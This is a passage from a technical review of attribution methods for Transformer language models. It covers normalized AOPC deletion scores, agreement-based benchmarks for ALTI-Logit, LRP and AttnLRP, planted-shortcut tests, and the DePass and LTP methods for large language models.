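| $f_1$ (linear) | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.50 |
| $f_2$ (linear) | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.35 |
| $f_3$ (OR) | 0.0, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.325 |
| $f_4$ (AND) | 0.7, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.925 | 0.3, 0.3, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.65 |

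A comprehensiveness of 0.65 would be impossible on the OR model and the worst possible result on the AND model.

In the OR and AND models, there is also no ranking that gets both the best comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency. On the OR model, for example, a method gets the best comprehensiveness by ranking $x_1$ and $x_2$ at the top, because the output drops only when both are gone. It gets the best sufficiency by ranking one feature from each pair at the top, because those two are enough to keep the output at 1. So when one method scores best on comprehensiveness and another on sufficiency, as on SNLI, neither is necessarily wrong.

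The highest possible AOPC also varies between real classifiers. On the short Yelp reviews, it was around 0.3 for the RoBERTa trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for the BERT trained on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first model but poor for the second.

### The normalized score

The remedy is to place each score between the two limits for the same model and text:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit} - \text{lower limit}}.$$

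This formula is the version in the paper's algorithm, and the published scores match it. The paper's displayed equation instead subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would put every score between −1 and 0. With the algorithm's version, a perfect explanation of either linear model gets a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.

Researchers had tried simpler corrections. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) rescales sufficiency by the effect of blanking out the whole text, to make comparisons between models fairer, and Ferreira and colleagues rescale both of their measures similarly. This rescaling helps when one model's probability falls further than another's on an empty input, but the probabilities of the four toy models all fall from 1 to 0 when every feature is masked, so their best scores stay as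 unequal as before.

### Finding the limits

For a short text, a program can find the exact limits by trying every possible order of masking. A text of 12 words has about 479 million orders, but they share only 4,096 different masked texts, so a program that stores its results needs to run the model at most 4,096 times. That number still doubles with each extra word.

For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search. To find the upper limit, the search masks each word on its own and keeps the few, say five, that cause the largest drops. It then tries masking each remaining word after each of these, keeps the five partial orders with the largest total drop so far, and repeats this step until every word is masked. A second search finds the lower limit by keeping the smallest totals.

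Beam search can miss the best order if it keeps too few candidates. On the OR model, masking any single feature has no effect, so a search that keeps only one candidate makes an arbitrary first choice. If it starts with $x_3$, it will mask $x_4$ next, because that lowers the output by 0.3 while masking $x_1$ or $x_2$ still has no effect. The resulting upper limit is 0.40 instead of 0.60. Too low an upper limit makes comprehensiveness scores look better than they should.

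Edin and colleagues therefore recommend doubling the number of candidates until the limits stop changing. Five candidates were enough for most of their datasets, but AG-News needed 1,000. They suspect that the AG-News models have groups of words that must all be removed before the prediction changes, as in the OR model. They could check beam search against the exact limits on the short Yelp reviews, and the results were close. For example, DecompX's normalized comprehensiveness on the RoBERTa trained on Yelp was 0.68 with beam search and 0.64 with the exact limits.

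The number of model runs needed to find the limits grows with the number of candidates times the square of the text's length. Five candidates and 100 tokens require on the order of 50,000 runs, compared with 100 for an ordinary AOPC score. The computation took about a minute per text for BERT on an A100, a data-center graphics processor, and about 10 minutes for a text of 512 tokens. Researchers can reuse the limits for every attribution method they test on the same model and texts.

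### What changes and what doesn't

Normalization can reverse comparisons between models. On the short Yelp reviews, DecompX scored 0.61 on the BERT trained on Yelp and 0.51 on the BERT trained on IMDB, but normalizing with exact limits changed these scores to 0.69 and 0.84. On AG-News, DecompX's two identical scores of 0.58 became 0.85 and 0.95.

To measure such changes, Edin and colleagues calculated Kendall rank correlations between the rankings before and after normalization.

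| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The rankings of methods within a model mostly stayed the same, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.99. Eight methods form 28 pairs, so a correlation of 0.81 means about three pairs switched order. The rankings of models changed more in most cases, but AG-News and SNLI had only three models each, so a single swap has a large effect there.

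For a single text and model, normalization can't change the order of methods, because it shifts and stretches every method's score in the same way. The order can change only when scores are averaged over texts. Suppose method A beats method B by 0.2 on a text where the limits are 0.8 apart, and B beats A by 0.1 on a text where they are 0.2 apart. A has the higher average AOPC. After normalization, A's lead on the first text is 0.25 and B's lead on the second is 0.5, so B has the higher average. Normalization gives more weight to texts whose limits are close together, where all possible rankings get similar scores.

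This leaves the earlier comparisons of vector-based and gradient-based methods mostly intact, because they ranked methods on the same model. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading conferences and journals that compared AOPC scores across models, for example to argue that a certain kind of training makes a model easier to explain. Those conclusions are more doubtful than the claim that DecompX beats integrated gradients on a particular BERT model.

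The size of each lead is less certain than which method is ahead. DecompX's original lead over the next-best method was about three times as large on SST-2 as on QNLI. But the two classifiers may have had very different limits, so this doesn't show that its advantage was really smaller on QNLI.

### The gap between 0.75 and 0.44

On the longer Yelp reviews, DecompX had a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the BERT trained on IMDB and 0.44 for the RoBERTa trained on the same data. The raw scores were 0.63 and 0.29, so normalization explains little of the gap. The other methods also did worse on this RoBERTa, with LIME falling from 0.54 to 0.16 and integrated gradients from 0.44 to 0.12.

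The architecture alone can't be the reason, because RoBERTa had the higher normalized score for DecompX of the two models trained on SST-2, on the same reviews (0.70 against 0.65). Edin and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa trained on IMDB violates an assumption that most attribution methods share, such as that each word contributes independently, but they acknowledge that they have not examined the model's workings to check.

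The score of 0.44 for the RoBERTa trained on IMDB might also be less bad than it looks. A normalized score of 0 belongs to the worst possible ranking, not a random one. In the toy models, a random ranking gets an average normalized comprehensiveness, over all 24 orders, of 0.50 on both linear models, 0.33 on the OR model and 0.67 on the AND model. A score of 0.6 is better than chance on the OR model but worse than chance on the AND model. If RoBERTa often has several words that can each support its prediction, as in the OR model, a random ranking would score low on it too.

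A random baseline would help settle this, but the eight methods did not include one. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* divides every score by a random baseline's score. That isn't enough on its own either, because perfect explanations of the two linear models would still get different scores, 1.20 and 1.44, given that a random ranking averages 0.625 on both. Comparing models properly probably requires both the limits and the chance level.

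A score of 0.44 also does not mean that DecompX found 44% of what the model relied on, because the upper limit comes from a search for the order that does the most damage. Some of that damage may occur because the model behaves oddly on half-masked text.

### Other independent evidence

There are still few independent tests of DecompX on classifiers. Besides this one, there is the SST-2 test by Ferreira and colleagues, which also favoured ALTI. Edin and colleagues tested neither ALTI nor GlobEnc, so their results support DecompX in particular and provide little evidence about other vector-based methods.

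The medical records paper by Edin, Borgholt and colleagues is sometimes relevant to this debate but did not test DecompX. It used a RoBERTa-based model that reads hospital discharge summaries and assigns diagnosis codes. Attention rollout, which GlobEnc and ALTI build on, had an F1 score of only 3.1% at finding the passages that human coders had marked as evidence, compared with 36.6% for the last layer's attention weights and 31.6% for gradient×input. Agreement with human coders measures plausibility, so these scores are only indirect evidence about faithfulness.

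The last layer's weights often favoured punctuation and other tokens without letters or digits, and the more they did so, the lower their comprehensiveness. The paper suggests that this happens because the model stores information about the surrounding words at these positions, so a high weight on a comma would reflect the words around it. A method that follows each token through all the layers should trace that information back to the right words, and the paper proposes GlobEnc and DecompX for future work. LIME and KernelSHAP took about 45 minutes per document on an A100, so a faster method that handles such records well would be useful.

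## Subject-verb agreement: testing attributions against a known answer

Deletion tests change the text, so a drop in the model's confidence may partly reflect how strange the altered text is. Known-answer tests avoid this problem by leaving the text unchanged. Researchers choose examples in which the right output depends on a particular word, and check whether an attribution method ranks that word highly.

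Researchers often use subject-verb agreement to test attributions against a known answer. In "A report about the Impressionists ___", the next word should be "has" rather than "have", because "report" is singular. If a model gives "has" a higher probability despite the plural noun next to the gap, researchers assume that it relied on "report", so a faithful heat map should highlight that word.

The attribution methods explain the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. If "has" gets a logit of 9.0 and "have" gets 7.5, the difference is 1.5. Many words raise both logits because they make a verb likely at that point. If "about" adds 1.0 to each, it adds nothing to the difference. Subtracting the logits therefore removes the general evidence for a verb and leaves the evidence for singular over plural.

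### Scoring a heat map against the subject

Arras and colleagues built a benchmark of about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences for this task. Each sentence has one to four nouns between the subject and the verb whose grammatical number differs from the subject's, so a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will fail. BERT receives the whole sentence with the verb masked, while GPT-2 and Llama 3 receive only the words before the verb. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, identified the subject of each sentence.

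Suppose a method produces these scores:

| A | report | about | the | Impressionists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

Three measures compare such scores with the known answer:

- The pointing game gives 1 if any subject token is among the $k$ highest-scored tokens and 0 otherwise. Arras and colleagues set $k$ to 2, so this heat map gets 1.
- Mean reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the highest-ranked subject token, averaged over all sentences. Here "report" ranks second, so the sentence gets 0.5.
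- Relevance mass accuracy is the subject's share of all the positive scores. Here it is 0.9 out of 2.0, or 0.45.

Arras and colleagues also tried a fourth measure, which requires a positive score for the subject and a zero or negative score for every other token. Gradient×input did best, but its result of about 0.5 was no better than that of random scores, and the other methods did worse. They concluded that the measure rests on a wrong assumption. In the example, it would count the positive score for "A" as an error, although "a" is a sign that the subject is singular.

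Random scores give a mean reciprocal rank of 0.15 on BERT, 0.36 on GPT-2 and 0.33 on Llama 3. BERT's chance level is lower because its inputs are longer, with a median of 28 tokens against 8 and 9 for the other two. A score of 0.4 would be well above chance on BERT but only slightly above it on GPT-2.

### ALTI-Logit

ALTI gives the same scores whatever the model predicts, so it can't explain why a model prefers "has" to "have". *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) solved this problem with ALTI-Logit, which divides the logit of a particular next word.

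In GPT-2, each attention block and each feed-forward network adds its output to a running total at every position. The final vector at the last position is therefore the sum of the starting embedding $x^0$, the attention outputs $a^l$ and the feed-forward outputs $m^l$ of all layers $l$. The model multiplies this vector by an output vector $u_w$ to get the logit of word $w$. Setting the final normalization aside,

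$$\text{logit}_w = x^0 \cdot u_w + \sum_l a^l \cdot u_w + \sum_l m^l \cdot u_w.$$

Each attention output is a sum with one term per position, so the method can calculate how much each position contributed to the logit in each layer. These contributions can be positive or negative. As in ALTI and DecompX, the method treats the attention weights and the standard deviations as constants.

After the first layer, the vector at a position is a mixture of several tokens, so ALTI-Logit uses ALTI's rollout to divide each position's contribution to the logit among the input tokens. In an example from the paper, the model predicts "time" after "Once upon a". The second and third positions add 10 and 4 to the logit. "Upon" makes up half of the vector at the second position and a quarter of the vector at the third, so it gets 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

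Ferrando and colleagues also tested a simpler version that skips this last step and credits each position's whole amount to the token at that position. On GPT-2 small, the simpler version did better when the important word was right before the prediction, as in "these children", with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.74 against 0.65. ALTI-Logit did better when the important word was far away, scoring 0.57 against 0.45 on agreement sentences with an average distance of 16 tokens. This makes sense because information from a distant word has more opportunity to pass through other positions.

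ALTI-Logit doesn't trace the feed-forward outputs back to tokens. It reports them as one amount per layer, so its token attributions can leave out real evidence. For example, Ferrando and colleagues found a feed-forward unit that favours the singular form of the verb when the subject is singular. ALTI-Logit includes this unit's effect in the total but attributes none of it to the subject.

### LRP and AttnLRP

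LRP works in the opposite direction. It starts with the logit, or here the difference between two logits, and passes it backward as "relevance". If a unit $j$ in a linear layer has output $z_j$ and relevance $R_j$, each input $z_i$ receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i\, w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j.$$

For example, if two inputs contributed 3 and −1 to an output of 2, and that output has a relevance of 4, the inputs get relevances of 6 and −2. An activation function has one input and one output, so its relevance passes through unchanged.

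LRP needs further rules for attention and normalization. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) identified attention heads and layer normalization as the main reasons gradients give unreliable explanations of Transformers. Its version of LRP treats the attention weights and the standard deviations in layer normalization as constants, so when the model multiplies an attention weight by a value vector, all the relevance goes to the value vector.

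Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) objected in *AttnLRP* that this ignores how the model computes the attention weights. The model takes the dot product of a query vector from the position that collects information and a key vector from the position that supplies it. The softmax function then turns the resulting scores into weights. AttnLRP also sends relevance back through this computation, so a word like "not" can get credit for changing where the model attends.

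At each product, AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each factor. The reasoning is that the product is zero if either factor is zero, so Shapley values with a baseline of zero would also split it equally. The half that goes to the attention weights then passes through the softmax. If $s_i$ is a raw score and $\alpha_i$ the resulting weight,

$$R_{s_i} = s_i \Big( R_{\alpha_i} - \alpha_i \sum_k R_{\alpha_k} \Big).$$

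Suppose two positions have raw scores of 2 and 0, which give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none. The first raw score then gets 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24, and the second gets 0. The query and the key each get half of the 0.24. The remaining 0.76 does not reach any token. Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss because softmax produces nonzero weights even when every raw score is zero, so some of its output does not come from the input.

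*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) showed that the result of equal splitting depends on the order of multiplication. For example, suppose a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If it multiplies 2 by 3 first, the 4 gets 12, and the 2 and 3 share the other 12, getting 6 each. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12, and the 3 and 4 get 6 each. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any one factor to zero would lower the output by 24.

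You et al. also compared both versions of LRP with leave-one-out scores for BERT on sentiment tasks. LRP with fixed attention weights agreed with those scores more closely than AttnLRP. Fixing the weights helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rules could be more useful in earlier layers.

Both versions may also miss the contribution of word order, which matters for grammar. According to *Revisiting LRP*, existing LRP methods for Transformers lose some of the relevance because they ignore positional encodings, which give the model its information about word order.

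Arras and colleagues computed AttnLRP as gradient×input with certain quantities held fixed, and found this 1.5 to 2 times as fast as using AttnLRP's original software. The software's PyPI page now recommends their approach.

### Results on six models

Arras and colleagues compared the three decomposition methods with gradient norm and gradient×input, using only sentences where the model chose the right verb form. For gradient×input they used the signed sum, and for gradient norm they reported the better result from two ways of measuring the gradient's length. The table gives the mean reciprocal ranks.

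| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALTI-Logit | not run | not run | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Gradient norm | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient×input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
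| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

All three decomposition methods beat both gradient methods on GPT-2 and Llama 3. ALTI-Logit does best on GPT-2, and AttnLRP does best on Llama 3 by a wide margin. On BERT-base, gradient norm is slightly ahead of AttnLRP, but the two tie on the pointing game and AttnLRP leads on relevance mass accuracy, 0.260 to 0.245, so neither is clearly better.

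Gradient×input is close to random on GPT-2 small and not much better on the other GPT-2 and Llama models. The signs of its scores were also unreliable in the deletion tests by Madsen and colleagues.

The comparison did not include DecompX. LRP, the most similar method tested, did better than gradient norm on GPT-2 and Llama 3 but worse on both BERT models. In deletion tests, DecompX had its clearest wins on BERT, so the two kinds of test may give conflicting results for this approach.

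Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results differ so much between model families with similar components. In their heat maps for Llama-3.2-1B, ALTI-Logit often gave a high score to the marker at the beginning of the text, which could push the subject from first place to second. This can't be the whole explanation, because the subject wasn't in the top two in 31% of the sentences.

A question-answering test by Achtibat and colleagues also provides some evidence about AttnLRP. They measured how often the highest-scored token was part of the answer in SQuAD v2, a dataset in which the answer to each question is marked in the text. Their test includes integrated gradients, which Arras and colleagues left out because they had no principled way to choose its settings.

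| Method | Mixtral 8x7b | Flan-T5-XL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AttnLRP | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| LRP with fixed attention | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Gradient×input | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.03 | 0.03 |

AttnLRP leads LRP by much more on Mixtral than on Flan-T5, which Achtibat and colleagues attribute to components that are simpler in Flan-T5. Mixtral uses another softmax to weight several feed-forward networks, and each of these networks multiplies together quantities that depend on the input. Llama 3's feed-forward networks also do this kind of multiplication, while GPT-2's do not, which may partly explain why AttnLRP overtakes LRP on Llama 3.

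The test assumes that the model relies only on the marked answer. Achtibat and colleagues call this assumption "not entirely accurate" but good enough to show a trend, and they present the results as evidence of plausibility. A model must also use the question to find the answer, so a faithful heat map could rank a word from the question highest.

AttnLRP's lead may also be limited to scores for input tokens. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scores attention heads and feed-forward networks instead. On its four agreement tasks, integrated gradients, gradient×input and AttnLRP came within 0.04 of one another. On one task, their results were 1.25, 1.21 and 1.23, respectively.

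### The cost of wrong labels

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on agreement sentences in a 2023 paper, but Arras and colleagues later found that many of the labels were wrong. The benchmark labelled the first subject in the sentence as the answer, even if it belonged to another verb. In "The critic says that the paintings in the museum ___", the next verb should agree with "paintings", but the benchmark's rule would select "critic", so a method that correctly highlighted "paintings" would lose points.

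On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank rose from about 0.60 with the old labels to 0.81 with corrected ones. Gradient norm changed much less, from between 0.42 and 0.51 on the old sets of sentences to 0.55 on the new benchmark. Wrong labels probably lower the scores of the best methods most, since a method that rarely finds the real subject has fewer correct answers to be marked wrong. ALTI-Logit was ahead with both sets of labels, but the wrong ones made its lead look smaller.

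The new labels are also imperfect, because the parser makes some mistakes and the Wikipedia sentences contain typing and grammar errors. Arras and colleagues removed about 1,000 sentences in which the parser did not find an ordinary subject for the verb. They don't expect the remaining errors to affect the comparison noticeably.

### Did the model use the subject?

Even with perfect labels, the test assumes that a model that chose the right verb relied on the subject, as grammar requires. The model may have relied on another word. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two sets of sentences for this reason. In "Many people have", for example, both "many" and "people" indicate the plural, so a model could use either to choose the right verb.

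The same problem probably affects some of the remaining sentences in such benchmarks. In "A report about the Impressionists has", the article "A" indicates a singular subject. If a model relied on "A" and an attribution method ranked it first, the method would be faithful but get a reciprocal rank of at most 0.5.

A model can also be right without much evidence. Always choosing the plural would give the correct answer in 67% of the sentences that Arras and colleagues kept. The six models had accuracies of 92% to 97%, but a general preference for the plural could still contribute to many of their correct answers, and that contribution shouldn't be attributed to any token.

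*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) gives another example of a right answer for the wrong reason. Models trained on an agreement task could get every main verb right by making it agree with the first noun in the sentence, without learning the grammatical rule. This shortcut doesn't undermine the attribution test when the first noun is the subject, because the model still uses the subject, which is all the test requires.

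Mohebbi and colleagues gave direct evidence for the assumption by blanking out "pictures", but only for one sentence. A benchmark could run a similar check on every sentence, for example by changing "report" to "reports" and keeping the sentence only if the model's preference flips. A flip would show that the subject matters, but not that it matters more than every other word.

The findings may not extend to all agreement sentences. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement, one of which is active only when the subject and verb are adjacent. The benchmark doesn't test explanations of that mechanism, because every sentence in it has another noun between the subject and verb.

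ALTI-Logit did worse on other grammatical tasks. In one, the model should prefer "Even Danielle also leaves" to "Even Danielle ever leaves", and the benchmark treats "even" as the deciding word. On GPT-2 small, the mean reciprocal rank for "even" was 0.79 with gradient norm, 0.60 with random scores and 0.42 with ALTI-Logit. Gradient norm also scored higher than ALTI-Logit, 0.75 to 0.50, on a task where the verb determines whether a person or a thing should follow, as in "Gerald is hated by the teachers" rather than "by the pie". The test can't show whether ALTI-Logit missed the words GPT-2 relied on or GPT-2 relied on different words from those the benchmark expects.

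### Planting the answer in the training data

Bastings and colleagues avoided most of this uncertainty by building a known answer into the data. They added artificial tokens to the vocabulary, inserted them into copies of real training texts, and set the labels of those copies according to the tokens. These copies made each dataset 20% larger. A model trained on the combined data learns to predict the labels from the artificial tokens, so a faithful method should rank those tokens first.

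Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, the token "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1. In the second, these tokens determine the label only if a third special token is also present. In the third, both tokens appear and the first one determines the label. For the second and third kinds, they also put single special tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not reveal the label.

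Two checks confirmed that the models used the shortcuts. The trained models were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts that all contained a shortcut. Models trained on the original data alone scored 50% on the same texts, which is chance level, so the rest of the text did not help predict the label. Agreement benchmarks have no equivalent of this second check.

The table shows the share of top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut for BERT. Bastings and colleagues looked at the top one or two tokens, depending on the size of the shortcut. The integrated gradients results use logits and the mask token as the baseline, which was generally the best configuration.

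| Method | SST-2, single token | SST-2, token in context | SST-2, ordered pair | IMDB, single token | IMDB, token in context | IMDB, ordered pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Gradient×input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

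Gradient norm, the simplest method, found nearly all the shortcut tokens. Gradient×input missed most of them for the single-token and ordered-pair shortcuts in SST-2. This matches the results for BERT in the agreement test, where gradient norm also did well and gradient×input did badly.

Getting an attribution's sign right matters less here than in deletion tests, because a planted shortcut decides the label almost entirely by itself and a method only has to find the tokens with the largest effect. Bastings and colleagues got very similar results when they chose shortcuts that contradicted the text's original label, which suggests that gradient norm can find a dominant cue even when other words point to a different label.

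The scores for integrated gradients depended heavily on its configuration. Using probabilities instead of logits lowered its score on the SST-2 single-token shortcut from 0.71 to 0.48. Using the padding token as the baseline raised that score to 0.79 but lowered the one for ordered pairs from 0.71 to 0.14. Increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 usually made little difference. A weak result for integrated gradients may therefore reflect one configuration rather than the method itself.

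The ranking also depended on the architecture, as it did in the agreement test. On an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, gradient×input found every single-token shortcut and 92% of the ordered-pair tokens on SST-2, while gradient norm found 95% and 51%, respectively.

Bastings and colleagues did not test any vector-based methods. Their experiment on BERT also leaves such methods little room to improve on gradient norm, which scored 0.99 or higher in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. A harder version, with several weaker cues that sometimes conflict, would be more likely to reveal any advantage of signed decompositions.

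## DePass and Layer-wise Target Propagation: tests on large language models

Most current language models generate text one token at a time instead of choosing among a few classes. Two recent methods adapt vector-based attribution to these models. DePass (2025) carries each token's part forward through the model, as DecompX does, while Layer-wise Target Propagation, or LTP (2026), works backward from the predicted token. Each method did best overall in its own developers' tests, but in the LTP tests, DePass often did worse than integrated gradients and plain attention weights.

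### Explaining the next token

For the prompt "Audible.com is owned by", an attribution method explains the logit of the next token, "Amazon". A longer answer has several tokens that could be explained. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) attributes every generated token to all the tokens before it and then averages the scores over sentences. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the total log-probability of the response, so each prompt token gets one score.

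The choice of output also affects the deletion test. Masking may lower the probability of "film" only because the model now assigns more probability to "movie". *Noiser* (2025) compares the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary before and after masking. It uses the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

Prompts can be much longer than the reviews in earlier tests. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study agent tasks with an average of 12,374 input tokens. At that length, splitting each position's vector into one part for every token up to that position would produce about 77 million vectors per layer.

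Most of these models also have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that they never learned to treat a zero or padding embedding as missing information. This is a problem for deletion tests and for integrated gradients, which needs a baseline. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) argues that integrated gradients performs poorly on large language models because the path from a zero baseline passes through unfamiliar inputs. In its example, the method attributed too much importance to early tokens and obscured the decisive word, "Columbia".

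### How DePass divides a neuron's output

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, treat the attention weights and normalization factors as constants, like DecompX. The main difference is in the feed-forward networks. If token $m$ contributes $a_m$ to the input of a unit, or neuron, DePass gives the token this share of the neuron's output:

$$\text{share}_m = \frac{\exp(a_m)}{\sum_{m'} \exp(a_{m'})}.$$

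In the earlier example, a GELU unit receives contributions of 3 and −1 from two tokens and outputs 1.954. DecompX divides this output into 2.93 and −0.98. DePass gives the tokens shares of 0.982 and 0.018, which come to 1.919 and 0.035.

Softmax shares are always positive, so the second token gets some credit for an output it reduced. A token that contributes nothing also gets a share, because $\exp(0) = 1$. If one token contributes 3 and 99 others contribute 0, the token that contributes 3 gets only 17% of the output. Final scores can still be negative, because a neuron's output may lower the logit.

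The scores add up to the logit. The table gives Hong and colleagues' scores for the prompt "The capital of France is" with two possible next tokens, and the difference between them.

| Token | "Paris" | "known" | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start marker | −0.30 | 0.09 | −0.39 |
| The | 1.20 | 1.91 | −0.71 |
| capital | 8.94 | 6.00 | 2.94 |
| of | 1.02 | 1.41 | −0.39 |
| France | 5.06 | 1.80 | 3.26 |
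| is | 1.20 | 1.41 | −0.21 |
| Sum | 17.12 | 12.62 | 4.50 |

"Capital" has the highest score for both continuations, but "France" does most to favour "Paris" over "known". DePass can produce both columns from one decomposed run, because only its last step depends on the chosen token. For "Paris", integrated gradients gave "capital" a normalized score of 0.84 and "France" 0.00, which is hard to believe because a model needs the country's name to pick the right capital.

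As with DecompX's rule for biases, a word's DePass score depends on when we combine its pieces. In one prompt, the two pieces of "Catalonia" scored 6.16 and 1.27, a total of 7.43, but the word scored 6.38 when DePass treated it as a single part from the start.

### The first tests of DePass

Hong and colleagues tested DePass on two tasks. In Known 1000, the model completes factual statements, such as the one about Audible. In indirect object identification, it completes short texts that name two people and stop just before the name of the one who receives something. In one example, Eleanor and Deanna are thinking about a trip and Eleanor wants to give away a watermelon, so the next word should be "Deanna". They compared DePass with three gradient-based methods (gradient×input, integrated gradients and a gradient version of SHAP) and three attention-based ones (average weights, last-layer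 weights and rollout).

On Llama-2-13B, DePass had substantially higher comprehensiveness than the other six methods on both tasks. Sufficiency was similar for all the methods, though the attention-based ones did slightly better. Hong and colleagues suggest that attention preserves more of the sentence's general structure.

The sufficiency test may also be too harsh to separate the methods. It removes the masked tokens and joins the rest into a new prompt, which can be very short and fragmented. In a related test on Llama-2-7B, keeping only the half of the tokens that DePass ranked highest still changed the answer's probability by 81.6%. The formula also takes the absolute value of the change, so an increase in the answer's probability counts the same as an equal decrease.

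The softmax has no theoretical justification, and Hong and colleagues call it heuristic. They support this choice by comparing it with other ways of dividing a neuron's output. On Known 1000 with Llama-2-7B, removing the top 10% of tokens changed the answer's probability by 80.8% with the softmax and by 59.4% with a linear rule closer to DecompX's.

Another experiment tested a practical use of DePass. Models were given a question along with a false statement, and a classifier was trained to detect untruthful content in their internal vectors. DePass then traced the classifier's signal back to the input tokens. On one set of factual questions, the false statements cut Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 57.5% to 10.2%. Masking the tokens that DePass identified raised it to 43.1%, while masking the tokens that the classifier itself flagged raised it to only 25.7%. DePass did better in 10 of the 12 combinations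 of model and dataset. The exceptions were two Qwen2 models on multiple-choice questions. The experiment had no gradient-based baseline, so it doesn't show how vector-based explanations compare with gradient-based ones.

### Sending the target backward

A next token's logit is the dot product of the final vector and that token's output vector. DePass carries the parts forward until it can calculate this product. Jantsch and colleagues, who developed LTP, carry the output vector backward. At each layer they compute an "effective target" for every position, a vector whose dot product with the vector at that position gives its contribution to the logit. When they reach the embeddings, token $k$'s score is

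$$\text{score}_k = e_k \cdot t_k^{(0)},$$

where $e_k$ is its embedding and $t_k^{(0)}$ is the effective target at that position.

If LTP held everything but the content fixed, it would equal gradient×input on the fixed network described earlier. But LTP also follows the routes by which tokens change the attention weights. For each attention head, it combines three backward paths:

$$g = \mu_V\, g_V + \mu_Q\, g_Q + \mu_K\, g_K.$$

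The value path $g_V$ covers the content that the head collects. The query and key paths, $g_Q$ and $g_K$, lead to the tokens that determine where the head attends. The default weights are 0.5 for values and 0.25 each for queries and keys.

Suppose a head puts weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on two positions, whose contents would add 5 and 0 to the logit if each got all the attention. The head's output then adds 3. The first position is 2 above that average, so the logit's sensitivity to its attention score is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The second is 3 below, so its sensitivity is 0.4 × (−3) = −1.2. These are standard softmax derivatives, and LTP passes them back through the query and key vectors.

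Llama's feed-forward networks multiply two factors, one of which acts as a gate, and LTP sends half of the target through each. LTP therefore handles content with a vector-based method and attention with a gradient-based one.

With the default weights, LTP's rules appear to match AttnLRP's, which also split each product equally between its factors. Jantsch and colleagues adopted AttnLRP's approach to the softmax but did not compare LTP with AttnLRP, so their results can't show that LTP improves on it.

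LTP's scores also don't add up to the logit. On 200 examples from Known 1000, the normalized gap between their sum and the logit averaged 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient×input. DePass has no such gap by design.

### Results on six language models

Jantsch and colleagues tested LTP on Known 1000, on SQuAD questions with answers of at most two words, and on 1,000 IMDb reviews of 200 to 500 characters. They masked tokens by setting their embeddings to zero. Recovery is the correct token's average probability when only the top-ranked tokens are kept, and disruption is its average probability when those tokens are masked. The total score is recovery minus disruption, so higher is better. The table gives total scores for Llama-3.1-8B.

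| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
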